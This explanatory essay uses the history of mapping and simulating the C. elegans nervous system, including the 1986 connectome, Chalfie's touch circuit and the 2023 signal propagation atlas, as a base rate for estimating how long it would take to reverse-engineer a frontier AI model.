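# What the worm C. elegans suggests about how long it takes to reverse-engineer a neural network

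## What it means to reverse-engineer a network, and what a base rate is

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about one millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite, by far the more common sex, has 302 neurons. White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) published a diagram of how these neurons connect in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, after some fifteen years of work with an electron microscope. Nobody has yet turned that diagram into a model that behaves like the worm. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* that no one could simulate any entire nervous system. In *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a 2025 essay, a neuroscientist who used to grow the worms lists simulation projects going back to about 1997 and considers all of them failures.

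The worm is therefore an obvious precedent for estimating how long it would take to reverse-engineer a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time). Using this precedent properly requires care about what "reverse-engineer" means and what we can infer about a future case from a past one.

### The worm

*C. elegans* lives in rotting vegetation and eats bacteria. (Corsi, Wightman and Chalfie (2015), in *A Transparent Window into Biology*, note that people often wrongly call it a soil worm.) In a laboratory dish it grows from egg to egg-laying adult in about three days. It crawls by sending waves of bending along its body, follows attractive chemicals to their source, seeks a preferred temperature, moves away from a light touch, and lays eggs mostly when food is plentiful. It also learns the saltiness and temperature at which it last ate, and heads back to them if it loses its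 food.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, chose the worm in the 1960s. He wanted to know how genes build a nervous system and how the nervous system then produces behaviour, and he thought answering either question required a full picture of the nervous system's structure. Brenner recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Nature's Gift to Science* (2002), that only an electron microscope could resolve the junctions between nerve cells, and that it shows a very small area at a time. So the animal had to be tiny, have few neurons and breed well enough for genetics. The fruit fly has around 100,000 neurons, which was too many. According to Emmons (2015), in *The beginning of connectomics*, the first specimen that Brenner's microscopist sliced gave poor images because it happened to be a dormant larva with an impenetrable skin. Brenner asked him to try again, and the adult worm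 came out clearly.

Every hermaphrodite grows the same 302 neurons in nearly the same places. White and colleagues sorted them into 118 classes and gave each cell a short name, such as VA3 for the third motor neuron in the class VA. If one researcher kills VA3 and another records its activity, they are studying the same cell and can pool their results. Nobody can do that with individual mouse neurons. The contacts between the worm's neurons do vary somewhat from one animal to the next, as Haspel and colleagues point out.

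### What a wiring diagram contains and leaves out

A neuron takes in signals from the outside world or from other neurons and passes signals on to other neurons or to muscles through two kinds of wired contact. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a chemical across a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres and receptors on the receiving cell respond, so the signal travels in one direction. At a gap junction, channels join the two cells directly and let electric current pass between them. The membranes there are only 2 to 3 nanometres apart, according to *Gap junctions*, an article on the worm's nervous system. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many contacts. The 1986 map has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 contacts from neurons onto muscles.

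The wiring diagram doesn't show the sign or strength of each connection. The sign is whether the connection excites its target (makes it more active) or inhibits it (makes it less active), and the strength is how much. Suppose neuron A contacts B, and B contacts C. If both connections excite, activity in A raises activity in C. If B inhibits C instead, activity in A lowers activity in C, but the diagram is the same in both cases.

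Emmons notes that electron micrographs cannot establish whether a chemical synapse excites or inhibits its target. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, which uses an updated version of the 1986 map, reports that researchers still lack direct electrical evidence on this and commonly assume that a particular set of 26 neurons is inhibitory. Researchers usually treat the number or size of the contacts as a stand-in for a synapse's strength. White and colleagues also acknowledged that some signalling molecules probably drift well beyond the contact where a neuron releases them and reach cells that have no wired connection to it. No wiring diagram includes this extrasynaptic signalling.

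### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a piece of arithmetic described in terms borrowed from biology. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as "replace anything below zero with zero". The result, called the unit's activation, becomes an input to other units. Each weight is a single number that gives both the sign and the strength of a connection, so a weight of −2 inhibits twice as strongly as a weight of −1.

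A network with six weights is enough to show the procedure. Feed it two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Unit P multiplies them by 1 and −1, unit Q multiplies them by −1 and 1, both units replace negative totals with zero, and the output adds P and Q together, each with a weight of 1:

$$P = \max(0,\; x-y), \qquad Q = \max(0,\; y-x), \qquad \text{output} = P + Q$$

| $x$ | $y$ | Activation of P | Activation of Q | Output |
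| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network computes the distance between two numbers. Finding that out takes a minute with a pencil.

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, does the same kind of arithmetic at a much larger scale. A computer turns the text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by weights and applies fixed rules, repeats this through many layers, and produces a score for every word or word-fragment that could come next. An automatic training procedure, rather than an engineer, set the weights by adjusting them little by little to improve the model's predictions, so there is no record of what any weight is for. But the developer has every weight on disk and can print out every activation for any text. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain an artificial network's behaviour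 by its internal computations, going from the numbers to a statement like "it computes the distance".

### Four tests of success

Haspel and colleagues observe that understanding a nervous system means being able to cure diseases for some neuroscientists, knowing what the activity represents for others, and being able to simulate it for others still. By their own standard for successful reverse engineering, researchers would have to work out how the output of every neuron and muscle cell depends on its inputs, combine these functions into one model, connect it to a simulated body, and check that it reproduces the worm's behaviour under a range of conditions, stimuli and disturbances. The model would also have to reproduce the differences between worms, so that a thousand simulated animals react to a stimulus the way a thousand real ones do.

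That standard combines several achievements, so it is easier to judge a case against four separate tests: a complete map, a simulation that behaves like the original, correct prediction of responses to new inputs or damage, and an explanation a person can follow.

A list of the six weights is a complete map of the little network above, much like a street plan. In Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate*, Oliver Hobert, a worm researcher at Columbia University, likewise compares the connectome to a road map that shows where cars can go but not when or where they are going.

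A person can pass the simulation test without knowing what the network computes, by copying its six weights into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet will give the same output as the original network for every pair of numbers.

To pass the prediction test, a person must predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. One such experiment is a lesion, the removal or disabling of one part of a system to see what stops working. If the lesion removes unit Q, the person should predict that the output will stay correct whenever $x$ is the larger number and drop to zero otherwise. Martin Chalfie made this kind of prediction about the worm in the 1980s. Working in Brenner's laboratory, he combined the wiring diagram with earlier evidence to predict which neurons drive the worm forward when something touches its tail and backward when something touches its head. He then killed those neurons with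 a laser, and the predictions held.

An explanation of the small network would be that P and Q each measure the gap in one direction, and at least one of them is always zero. Someone who knew this could rebuild the network from scratch or spot a wrong weight in a faulty copy.

Passing one test does not guarantee passing the others. A person can run a copy of a computer program or a language model without knowing how it works. Anyone who has an artificial network's weights already has the map and the simulation. They can also pass much of the prediction test by running the network to see how it responds to a new sentence or to the loss of a unit. But a language model has far too many possible inputs to run them all, so ruling out a bad response to an input nobody has tried takes something closer to an explanation.

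Neuroscientists have tended to hope that a simulation would also provide an explanation. Haspel and colleagues quote Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand". Taken literally, this makes creating a thing necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient. The spreadsheet typist meets the condition without understanding anything. Haspel and colleagues seem to accept this, because they describe a validated model as a first step, after which researchers would experiment on the model to work out what its parts do.

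A simulation can also look right for the wrong reasons. Tuthill and three co-authors built one like that on purpose in *The digital sphinx* (2026). They took the worm's connectome and a physical model of a fruit fly's body, fed sensory information from the fly's body into the worm's network, and trained an artificial network by trial and error to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked very much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, and no animal has ever combined the two, so the walking was evidence of what the training could achieve, not of anything about worms or flies. The paper is a preprint reviewed by the journal *eLife*, whose editors called the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more extensive analyses.

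*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses two words for this difference. An emulation recreates the internal architecture and lets the behaviour arise from it, while a simulation aims only to match the behaviour. Many worm researchers say "simulation" for both. In practice, the prediction test separates the two, especially when it involves damage. If a model has the right internal architecture, removing a part should produce the same fault as removing the corresponding part of the animal.

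Much of the disagreement over the worm's connectome comes from people judging it by different standards. At a debate at Columbia in 2012, the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon said that the connectome by itself "has not explained anything", arguing that no one had a comprehensive model of how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviours. Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades, answered in Scientific American that much of what biologists knew about its rapid behaviours had come through the connectome. Nobody had the account of the whole animal that Movshon wanted, but there were many successful predictions about small circuits, which is what Bargmann was counting.

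### Base rates and reference classes

Suppose a town wants to know how long its new school will take to build. The contractor adds up the stages in the plan and gets eighteen months. The town clerk instead looks up the last ten schools built in the county. They took between twenty and forty-eight months, and half took more than thirty. Thirty months is probably the better guess, even if the clerk can find no mistake in the plan, because the past projects include delays from strikes, floods and lost permits that no plan lists.

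The clerk's figure is a base rate, a measure of how often or how fast something happened in past cases. The ten schools are the reference class, the set of cases chosen for the count. Choosing that set is the difficult part. The clerk could have used all public buildings, or only schools on sloping sites, and gotten a different number each time, and no calculation can determine which set is right. If an eleventh school is still under construction after fifty months, the clerk knows only that it will take longer than that, and leaving it out will make the county look faster than it is.

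The worm project is unfinished in this sense, because forty years after 1986 no one has passed the simulation test. Its plans have also been optimistic. *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* observes that every five years or so, people predict a full simulation within the next decade.

*Whole Brain Emulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, revisits a 2011 literature review that treated the worm as an indicator of progress towards emulating human brains. The argument was that computers had been able to handle the worm's 302 neurons for at least as long as the wiring had been known, so a lack of computing power was not holding the work up. Ten years after the review, the post concluded that there had been no progress. The worm is a fairly convincing indicator for human brains, because emulating it is a smaller version of the same task, and anyone who cannot do the smaller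 version is unlikely to manage the larger one.

The comparison with a frontier model is much less direct, because the model's developer already has the sign and strength of every connection, which the worm's diagram lacks. Whether we can use the worm's record to estimate how long a frontier model would take depends on how researchers spent the forty years. If they spent most of them trying to make sense of a network whose parts and connections they already knew, AI researchers should expect similar trouble. But if most of the time went into measuring things that an AI developer already has, the worm's delay is only weak evidence about AI, however long it lasts.

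## The 1986 wiring diagram of the worm and the behaviour it explained

The hard part of the fifteen years' work on the diagram was following thin fibres by eye through thousands of photographs.

### Slicing and tracing

Neurons reach one another through long fibres called processes, which run side by side in bundles. Many are only about 50 nanometres across (*Computer Assisted Assembly of Connectomes from Electron Micrographs*), so the group needed an electron microscope and very thin slices of tissue.

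White and colleagues soaked worms in osmium tetroxide, a chemical that preserves tissue and makes cell membranes stand out, then cut each worm in half and set the halves in resin. Nichol Thomson, the group's microscopist, used a diamond knife to slice the halves crosswise into sections about 50 nanometres thick. A whole worm cut this thin yields about 20,000 sections. The team photographed every section of the nerve ring, a dense band of fibres around the worm's throat that is the closest thing it has to a brain. Where the fibres ran in simple bundles, photographing every third section was usually enough. They made about 8,000 prints in all.

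Brenner wanted a computer to do the tracing. In 1969 he hired John White, who had just finished a physics degree, to build the system. The computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, and the team had to write an operating system for it before they could start on the worm. According to Emmons, the system eventually worked, but never well enough. White and Eileen Southgate, a technician, did most of the tracing by hand.

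The researchers labelled the outline of one process by hand on a print, found and labelled the same outline on the next print, and continued until the process reached a cell body. If two labelled tracks merged, they were branches of one neuron, so the researchers had to replace one set of labels with the other. They then went back along each process and listed its contacts. A chemical synapse appears as a dark patch on the sending cell's membrane beside a cluster of vesicles, tiny bubbles that hold the signalling chemical. At a gap junction, the two cells' membranes run flat, dark and very close together.

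Every contact between two cells should have appeared on both cells' lists. If it was on only one, the team checked the prints again. The most common mistake was swapping two labels while following a long, featureless bundle. The team caught these swaps when a process seemed to join two cell bodies, or none, or when the left side of the worm didn't match the right. A swap that produced a normal-looking neuron could have gone unnoticed.

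In the 1990s biologists learned to make chosen neurons glow in living worms, which let them compare the actual routes of the neurons' fibres with the traced ones. Emmons reports, from a personal communication, that this turned up only one tracing error. That is strong evidence that the traced routes are right, but it doesn't confirm the thousands of individual synapses along them.

The manuscript reached the Royal Society in August 1984 in six loose-leaf notebooks. It was 450 pages long, 350 over the limit, and the society took until 1986 to find the money and print it.

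### One map from several worms

The 1986 diagram is a composite of several worms. No single series of sections covered the whole animal, so White and colleagues joined several. One came from an old hermaphrodite and ran from the head to beyond the middle of the body. Another covered the tail. The team had not reconstructed the stretch between them in any hermaphrodite, so they filled it with sections from a male. This was possible because the cells are so consistent that the team could recognise the same neuron in two worms wherever the series overlapped. The male's motor neurons in that stretch were also much like the hermaphrodite's motor neurons further forward. The team used a further series, from a larva in its last stage before adulthood, to check the nerve ring but left it out of the final map.

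The 1986 wiring diagram was less complete than people often say. White and colleagues wrote in their abstract that it covered "most of the morphologically identifiable synaptic connections in a typical animal". They left out the pharynx, the muscular throat that pumps in food, because Albertson and Thomson had already mapped its nearly separate nervous system in 1976. They also reported that a worm synapse often faces two neighbouring processes, and sometimes three, usually with no visible marking on the receiving side. Tracing more micrographs would therefore not show which neighbours receive the signal.

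Dmitri Chklovskii's group revisited the map a quarter of a century later. In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) described a major gap in the ventral cord, the bundle of nerve fibres along the worm's belly that drives crawling. Earlier attempts to assemble a whole diagram had filled the gap by assuming that the traced neurons were typical of the untraced ones, and network scientists had then published statistics on the result. Varshney and colleagues combined the original data with other researchers' reconstructions and new micrographs, and added or changed more than 3,000 contacts.

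Their diagram covers 279 neurons, the full 302 except the 20 in the pharynx and three that make no synapses with other neurons. *Functional Connectomics from Data* (2017) gives its totals as 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 gap junctions and 1,410 contacts onto muscle. The first two are well above the 1986 figures of about 5,000 and 600, but the muscle figure is below the earlier 2,000, so the revision did more than add missing connections.

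Even then, Varshney and colleagues estimated that their diagram was only about 90 per cent complete. Staining for synapses suggested that about 5 per cent of the chemical ones were still missing, mostly from thinly sampled nerve cords along the body. Many gap junctions were probably missing too, because they are hard to see in ordinary micrographs. The wiring for the rear part of the mid-body still came from the male.

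The male worm has 383 neurons, more than the hermaphrodite. Most of the extra ones are in the tail, where they control mating, and the tail also has much more wiring. Emmons's laboratory published the wiring of the male tail in 2012, using Thomson's old micrographs and new software. This work nearly doubled the number of known synapses in the nervous system, and with the software in place it took two years instead of more than ten. The software also measured the size of each connection, which indicates its strength better than the number of contacts does.

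In 2019 Steven Cook, Emmons and others published maps in *Nature* that covered both adult sexes from the sense organs to the muscles and included the male head for the first time. WormAtlas, an online atlas of the worm's anatomy, describes them as a modern update to the 1986 paper. Many connections found in both sexes differ in strength between them. The maps still don't show whether any connection is excitatory or inhibitory.

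A map of this quality came 33 years after the first, but hardly anyone was working on one for most of that time. Emmons writes that the effort behind the first connectome discouraged people, and that no one tried again until computers had improved enough. A base rate that counts all 33 years as mapping time would make mapping look much harder than it was.

### Variation between worms

White and colleagues had already noticed that their worms didn't match exactly. A neuron called RID sent its process round the left side of the nerve ring in one animal and round the right side in another. This was probably harmless, since the process kept the same neighbours either way. In one worm, another neuron, RMFR, lacked the branch that normally carries all its contacts onto muscle. White and colleagues took this for an error in development and suggested that such errors might make genetically identical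 worms behave differently. Some small, faint synapses also appeared in only some animals.

The first comparisons covered only parts of the body. Hall and Russell (1991), in *The posterior nervous system of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, listed every synapse among the 40 tail neurons of two genetically identical worms and compared the lists with the 1986 data. Summarising such work, Varshney and colleagues later put the reproducibility of connections at more than 75 per cent.

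In 2021 Daniel Witvliet, Mei Zhen and others published a much larger comparison in *Nature*. They reconstructed the brains of eight genetically identical hermaphrodites at ages from hatching to adulthood. The overall shape of the brain and the positions of the fibres stayed much the same throughout, but the chemical synapses changed a good deal. Some of these changes appeared consistently as the worms grew up, while others differed from worm to worm with no pattern. About 40 per cent of the connections between pairs of cells were not consistent across animals, but these tended to be weak and contained only about 16 per cent of all the synapses.

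How much this matters depends on whether weak connections affect behaviour. If only the strong ones do, the composite map describes any worm fairly well. If the weak ones do too, even a perfect model of the composite could fail to predict a particular worm's behaviour, and its builders would struggle to tell whether they had made a mistake. Either way, the network differs slightly between animals, and no researcher has had the full wiring diagram of a worm while watching it behave, because making the diagram requires killing and slicing the worm.

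### The touch-withdrawal circuit

The diagram's best success is Chalfie's account of why a worm moves backward when touched on the head and forward when touched on the tail. He, John Sulston, White and others published the full analysis in 1985, a year before the diagram came out. They touched the worms with an eyebrow hair.

They started with the six neurons that feel the touch. These have long processes that run just under the skin and contain unusually large microtubules (stiff protein tubes). Two called ALM and one called AVM cover the front of the body, and two called PLM cover the rear. The sixth, PVM, also has its cell body towards the rear. When Chalfie and Sulston killed the touch cells with a laser focused through a microscope, the worms stopped reacting to the hair.

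The diagram then supplied candidates for the next step in the circuit. The touch cells connect to many neurons, but a few pairs of interneurons (neurons that sit between sensory and motor neurons) also connect heavily to the motor neurons of the ventral cord. AVA, AVD and AVE contact the A-type motor neurons, while AVB and PVC contact the B-type. The two types send their fibres in opposite directions along the body, which suggested that one drives crawling backward and the other forward. The 1985 analysis covered six touch cells, five pairs of interneurons and 69 motor neurons.

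A stroke on the head activates the front touch cells, ALM and AVM, which pass current through gap junctions to AVD. AVD excites the A-type motor neurons, partly through AVA, and the worm backs up. ALM and AVM also make chemical synapses onto the interneurons for forward movement. The rear touch cells are connected the opposite way, with gap junctions onto PVC and chemical synapses onto AVA and AVD.

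The wiring diagram doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits. If all the contacts in the touch circuit were excitatory, a touch anywhere would drive the worm forward and backward at once. Chalfie's group inferred from the worm's behaviour that the chemical synapses are inhibitory, so that each touch activates one set of interneurons and suppresses the other.

Killing cells tested the rest:

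| Cells | Position in the diagram | Result of killing them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ALM and AVM | Touch cells for the front | Worm no longer backs away from a light touch on the front |
| PLM | Touch cells for the rear | Worm no longer moves forward from a light touch on the rear |
| PVM | Resembles AVM inside, but contacts different neurons | Touch response survives |
| AVD | From the front touch cells to the A-type motor neurons | Young larvae lose the backward response; older worms have another route |
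| PVC | From the rear touch cells to the B-type motor neurons | Worm loses the forward response to touch |
| AVA | Main input to the A-type motor neurons | Backward crawling suffers; forward crawling survives |
| AVB | Main input to the B-type motor neurons | Forward crawling suffers |
| DA (A type), in larvae | Motor neurons to the muscles of the back | Worm cannot crawl backward properly |
| DB (B type), in larvae | Motor neurons to the muscles of the back | Worm cannot crawl forward properly |

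PVM is the most instructive entry because its wiring was a better guide to its role than its appearance or even its ability to feel touch. Its interior looks almost the same as AVM's under the microscope, which would suggest that it is a touch cell for the escape response. But its main output goes to a different sensory neuron, PDE, and not to the interneurons that control crawling, and killing it made no difference to the escape. *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* adds that PVM does respond to gentle touch on the rear of the body, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for the escape.

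A newly hatched worm depends on AVD to back away from a touch. As it matures, a second route develops through AVB. Although AVB drives forward movement, it also has many synapses onto AVA, which gives the signal a plausible way into the circuit for backward movement.

These findings have held up. *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation*, a 2025 paper, treats the role of PVC as firmly established, citing experiments that killed the cells, switched them on with light, and recorded their activity. *Neural Interactome*, a simulation built on the wiring diagram, also reproduced the finding that worms can still crawl forward after losing AVA.

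Part of the evidence came from *Ascaris*, a parasitic worm of pigs that is about a hundred times longer than *C. elegans* but has recognisably the same kinds of motor neuron. Its cells are big enough to record from with an electrode, and recordings showed which types excite muscle and which inhibit it. They supported the idea that the D-type motor neurons relax one side of the body while the other side contracts. The wiring diagram had suggested this because those neurons receive their input on one side of the worm and contact muscle on the other.

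So the explanation drew on the map, the laser, the *Ascaris* recordings and a behaviour with two clear outcomes. The path from skin to muscle is also short, and it is only a small part of the worm's sense of touch. At least 46 of the worm's 302 neurons probably detect touch of some kind, according to *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, and harsh touch to the body depends on different neurons from gentle touch.

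### A prediction about a neuron nobody had studied

The touch experiments began with a known behaviour and used the diagram to find the cells responsible. In a 2017 paper in *Nature*, Gang Yan, Albert-László Barabási, William Schafer and others started from the diagram instead. They calculated which neurons ought to matter for movement, then killed some of them to test the predictions.

The method comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system through its inputs. Suppose a signal enters at the touch cells. How many of the worm's muscles could it steer independently of one another? In the simplest model, the activity of every neuron and muscle changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of its inputs:

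$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

Here $x$ lists the activity of all $N$ cells, $A$ contains the connections between them, $u$ is the outside signal, $B$ marks the touch cells where it enters, and $C$ picks out the muscles $y$. The number of muscles that the signal can steer independently is

$$\text{rank}\,[\,CB,\; CAB,\; CA^2B,\; \dots,\; CA^{N-1}B\,]$$

The term $CAB$ covers routes one connection long from a touch cell to a muscle, $CA^2B$ covers routes two connections long, and so on. The rank is the largest number of muscles whose patterns of routes are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others.

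In a toy worm with two touch cells and two muscles, touch cell 1 reaches muscle 1 through either neuron J or neuron K, but touch cell 2 reaches muscle 2 only through neuron L. The signal can steer both muscles, so the rank is 2. Removing K leaves the rank at 2, because J still connects touch cell 1 to muscle 1, whereas removing L lowers it to 1. By this calculation, L matters and K does not. For almost any choice of connection strengths, the rank depends only on which connections exist, so the method can work from a map that lacks signs and strengths.

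The calculation picked out 12 classes of neuron in the real diagram. Earlier laser experiments had already implicated 11 of them in movement, but the other, a single motor neuron in the tail called PDB, was a surprise. White and colleagues had seen PDB make a few contacts onto the muscles of the back but had found no synapses onto it, and they guessed that its long fibre might sense something. The calculation can only pick out neurons that the touch signal reaches, so the prediction about PDB probably depended partly on later revisions of the map.

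Normal worms make most of their sharpest turns towards the belly. When the team killed the neuron PDB, the worms lost much of that bias.

They also tested predictions about individual cells within a class. The 1986 circuit diagrams group all members of a class together, including the six DD motor neurons along the body. The calculation implied that killing a single DD neuron would affect movement only if it was DD04, DD05 or DD06. Killing DD04 or DD05 disturbed the bending of the rear of the body, but killing DD02 or DD03 did not. Chew, Walker and colleagues (2017) released recordings of worms from this line of work in *Recordings of Caenorhabditis elegans locomotor behaviour following targeted ablation of single motorneurons*.

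This meets the prediction test, since nobody had tried this damage before, but the prediction was fairly weak. The calculation indicated that a worm without PDB should lose some control over its muscles. It did not indicate that the worm would bend the wrong way, which can't be worked out from the rank of a matrix. The 11 other classes were less of a test because people already knew they mattered, though missing them would have counted against the method.

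*Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, a 2020 follow-up, extended the calculation to the loss of two or three neurons at a time, with the 95 muscle cells of the body wall as the outputs. That made 38,781 pairs and 3,580,779 triples. No laboratory could test that many combinations by killing neurons with a laser, so a calculation that narrows them down is useful even if its predictions are often wrong.

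### What the diagram is worth

Most researchers who work on the worm regard the diagram as indispensable. Shawn Xu of the University of Michigan told Scientific American that nearly every study of the worm's nervous system that involves behaviour had benefited from it. His own laboratory used it to identify four neurons in the body that respond to light, an ability no one expected in an animal that lives mostly in the dark. Cornelia Bargmann said her group consults the wiring diagrams every time it does an experiment, as a starting point for hypotheses. By 2015 other papers had cited the 1986 paper more than 2,500 times.

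This heavy use is good evidence that the diagram is useful, but it doesn't answer Anthony Movshon's complaint that the diagram doesn't explain anything by itself. The touch circuit is a better answer, because its connections explained a large part of the behaviour. How strong an answer it is depends on how many of the worm's other behaviours can be explained this way.

Emmons, who has spent much of his career on these maps, thinks that a quick reflex is a special case. In the ventral cord, the diagram clearly shows the classes of motor neuron and the interneurons that command them. He writes that no clear circuits were apparent in the nerve ring and the clusters of cells beside it, which control most of the worm's behaviour. Information flows broadly from sensory neurons towards muscles, but the neurons have so many cross-connections that a signal could get from almost any one of them to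 almost any other in a few steps. A researcher can therefore learn very little from the diagram about which route the worm uses.

A worm looking for food, for example, moves towards an attractive smell by alternating between straight runs and turns. It turns less often when the smell is getting stronger and more often when it is getting weaker. The worm's overall direction is predictable, but the timing of each turn appears to be random, so a model can predict only how likely a turn is at a given moment. Nothing in the wiring diagram looks like a mechanism that sets this probability.

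The diagram falls short on egg-laying in a different way. Killing the two HSN neurons stops egg-laying, and the diagram shows their contacts onto the muscles of the vulva. But egg-laying also depends on the food supply, so information about food must reach the HSN neurons. White and colleagues found only a few synapses onto them, and suggested that they might sense something directly or receive signals carried by molecules drifting from elsewhere in the body. In the second case, the diagram is missing the connection that determines when the worm lays eggs.

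A single synapse can also work differently depending on the stimulus. DiLoreto, Chute and colleagues (2019), in *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, describe a sensory neuron, ASH, that makes the worm retreat both from a touch on the nose and from a very concentrated solution. A touch activates ASH weakly, and the interneurons connected to ASH respond through one type of receptor. A concentrated solution activates ASH strongly, and the interneurons respond through a second type as well. The wiring is identical in both cases. DiLoreto and colleagues conclude that the pattern of physical connections cannot predict how the nervous system works as a whole, but they still recommend the diagram as a source of hypotheses.

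Studies of other small nervous systems support the same conclusion. Crabs and lobsters have a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach, and biologists have mapped its connections. Eve Marder of Brandeis University and others showed that a neuron in this cluster can switch from the circuit that squeezes one part of the stomach to the one that moves the stomach's teeth, depending on which signalling molecules are in the surrounding fluid.

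Even the diagram's defenders concede much of this. Bargmann opposed a crash programme to map larger brains because "we are not quite good enough at reading them". Emmons had improved maps of both sexes when he wrote, in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (2024), that the circuits underlying behaviour were still incompletely described and the functions of many neurons were unknown. He used the new maps to sort the network into ten communities of neurons that correspond to broad categories of behaviour, and to suggest roles for classes of neuron that no one had studied. Those suggestions are hypotheses that need to be tested with the kind of experiment done on PDB.

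The sceptics therefore seem to be right about most of the worm's behaviour, though the enthusiasts seem to be right about the short paths near the muscles. The nerve ring is the part of the record most relevant to artificial networks. White and colleagues traced it completely in two animals, so missing connections are not a good explanation for why its circuits still weren't visible. Researchers had to measure the signals themselves to find out how much of the difficulty came from not knowing the signs and strengths of the connections.

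## Measured signals against the wiring diagram

Andrew Leifer's group at Princeton University measured these signals across most of the worm's head. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), they activated one neuron at a time in living worms and recorded which other neurons responded, how strongly, how fast, and whether their activity rose or fell. They could then compare the results with predictions from the wiring diagram.

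### How the experiment worked

The calcium level inside a neuron rises when the neuron is active. In calcium imaging, biologists add a gene to the worm so that its neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium. A microscope can then film the head and show which neurons are active. This method is slower than the signals it tracks. The Princeton microscope scanned the head twice a second, whereas a chemical synapse acts within milliseconds.

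In optogenetics, biologists give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that a flash of light activates any neuron that makes it. Leifer's group put such a protein in every neuron, so they needed a laser spot about the size of one cell to activate only the neuron they wanted. When they deliberately aimed the laser four micrometres off in depth, the neuron did not respond. The worms also carried a set of coloured markers called NeuroPAL, which let the researchers identify each glowing neuron.

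Calcium imaging alone can't show which neuron affects which. If neuron A drives both B and C, the activity of B and C will rise and fall together even though neither affects the other. To find out whether B affects C, researchers have to activate B and watch C. Neuroscientists increasingly call what these experiments measure "causal connectivity" (Simons Foundation, 2022).

The researchers held each worm still with a paralysing drug and tiny plastic beads. The worm stayed awake, and its throat kept pumping. Every 30 seconds, a computer located the neurons in the latest image, usually picked one at random, and stimulated it with a flash of light lasting up to half a second. The flashes produced responses about as large as those produced by a smell. The researchers tested 113 worms, for up to 40 minutes each.

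The recordings covered 186 of the 188 neurons in the head. The group measured 23,433 pairs, counting A to B and B to A separately, or 66 per cent of the possible pairs in the head. They measured some pairs only once and others as many as 59 times.

A neuron's calcium signal fluctuates even without stimulation, so the group compared the activity after each flash with recordings made without flashes. They set the threshold for a response so that spontaneous fluctuations would account for only about 5 per cent of the pairs listed as functionally connected. The list contained 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent. A separate test identified pairs that the group could confidently call unconnected. Many pairs met neither standard, including some whose recordings look like a response by eye, so 6 per cent is a lower bound.

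Two neurons can be functionally connected without touching. On average, the functionally connected pairs were 2.1 contacts apart by the shortest wired route. Activating AVE raised the activity of AVA. Both are interneurons for backward crawling in the touch circuit, and the diagram shows many contacts between them, but part of the signal may still have gone through other neurons.

About 11 per cent of the functional connections were inhibitory. The true share is probably higher, because a drop in activity only shows up in a neuron that is already active.

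### The comparison with the wiring

The atlas broadly matched the wiring diagram. Directly wired pairs of neurons were more likely to be functionally connected than other pairs, and the likelihood fell as the shortest wired route got longer. But the group could confidently call a large fraction of the directly wired pairs functionally unconnected.

A signal can take every available route between two neurons at once, so the number of contacts between them isn't a fair prediction of how one will respond to the other. Randi and colleagues therefore used a model of the whole network. They set the strength of each connection from the number of contacts, averaged over four wiring diagrams, three from adults and one from a last-stage larva. They inferred whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory from gene activity data, which show what chemical the sending neuron releases and what receptors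 the receiving neuron makes. They assumed the connection was excitatory where these data were ambiguous. They used values common in worm modelling for timing and other properties. They then injected current into each model neuron and recorded the largest voltage change in every other one.

The pairs for which the model predicted a large response did tend to have stronger measured responses than the rest. Among the pairs for which it predicted almost nothing, however, some had large responses too. Over all pairs, the agreement had an $R^2$ below zero. The definition is

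$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a measured response, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for it, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of all the measured responses. A perfect prediction gives 1. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and anything below 0 is worse than that.

Suppose three neurons have measured responses of 1, 3 and 2, and the model predicts 1, 1 and 0. Because the model's output is in volts and the measurements are in brightness, the researchers may multiply all the predictions by one number to get the best match. Here that number is 2, which gives predictions of 2, 2 and 0. The squared errors add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Guessing the average, 2, for every neuron would give squared errors of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so $R^2$ is 1 − 6/2 = −2. Most of the model's error comes from the third neuron, which responded although the model predicted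 0, and a prediction of 0 stays 0 whatever it is multiplied by.

The poor fit might have come from the signs and strengths, which the researchers had to estimate. To check this, they used the signs and strengths that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections missing from the diagram. The fit improved but stayed poor.

This result was discouraging for anyone who thought the worm's wiring diagram lacked only the signs and strengths of its connections. It isn't conclusive, because the model relied on simplifying assumptions about timing and how neurons respond to their inputs, and the researchers say errors in those assumptions would also worsen the fit. They point out that some of the disagreement is visible without a model, such as the directly wired pairs with no measurable response.

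### Signals that bypass the wiring

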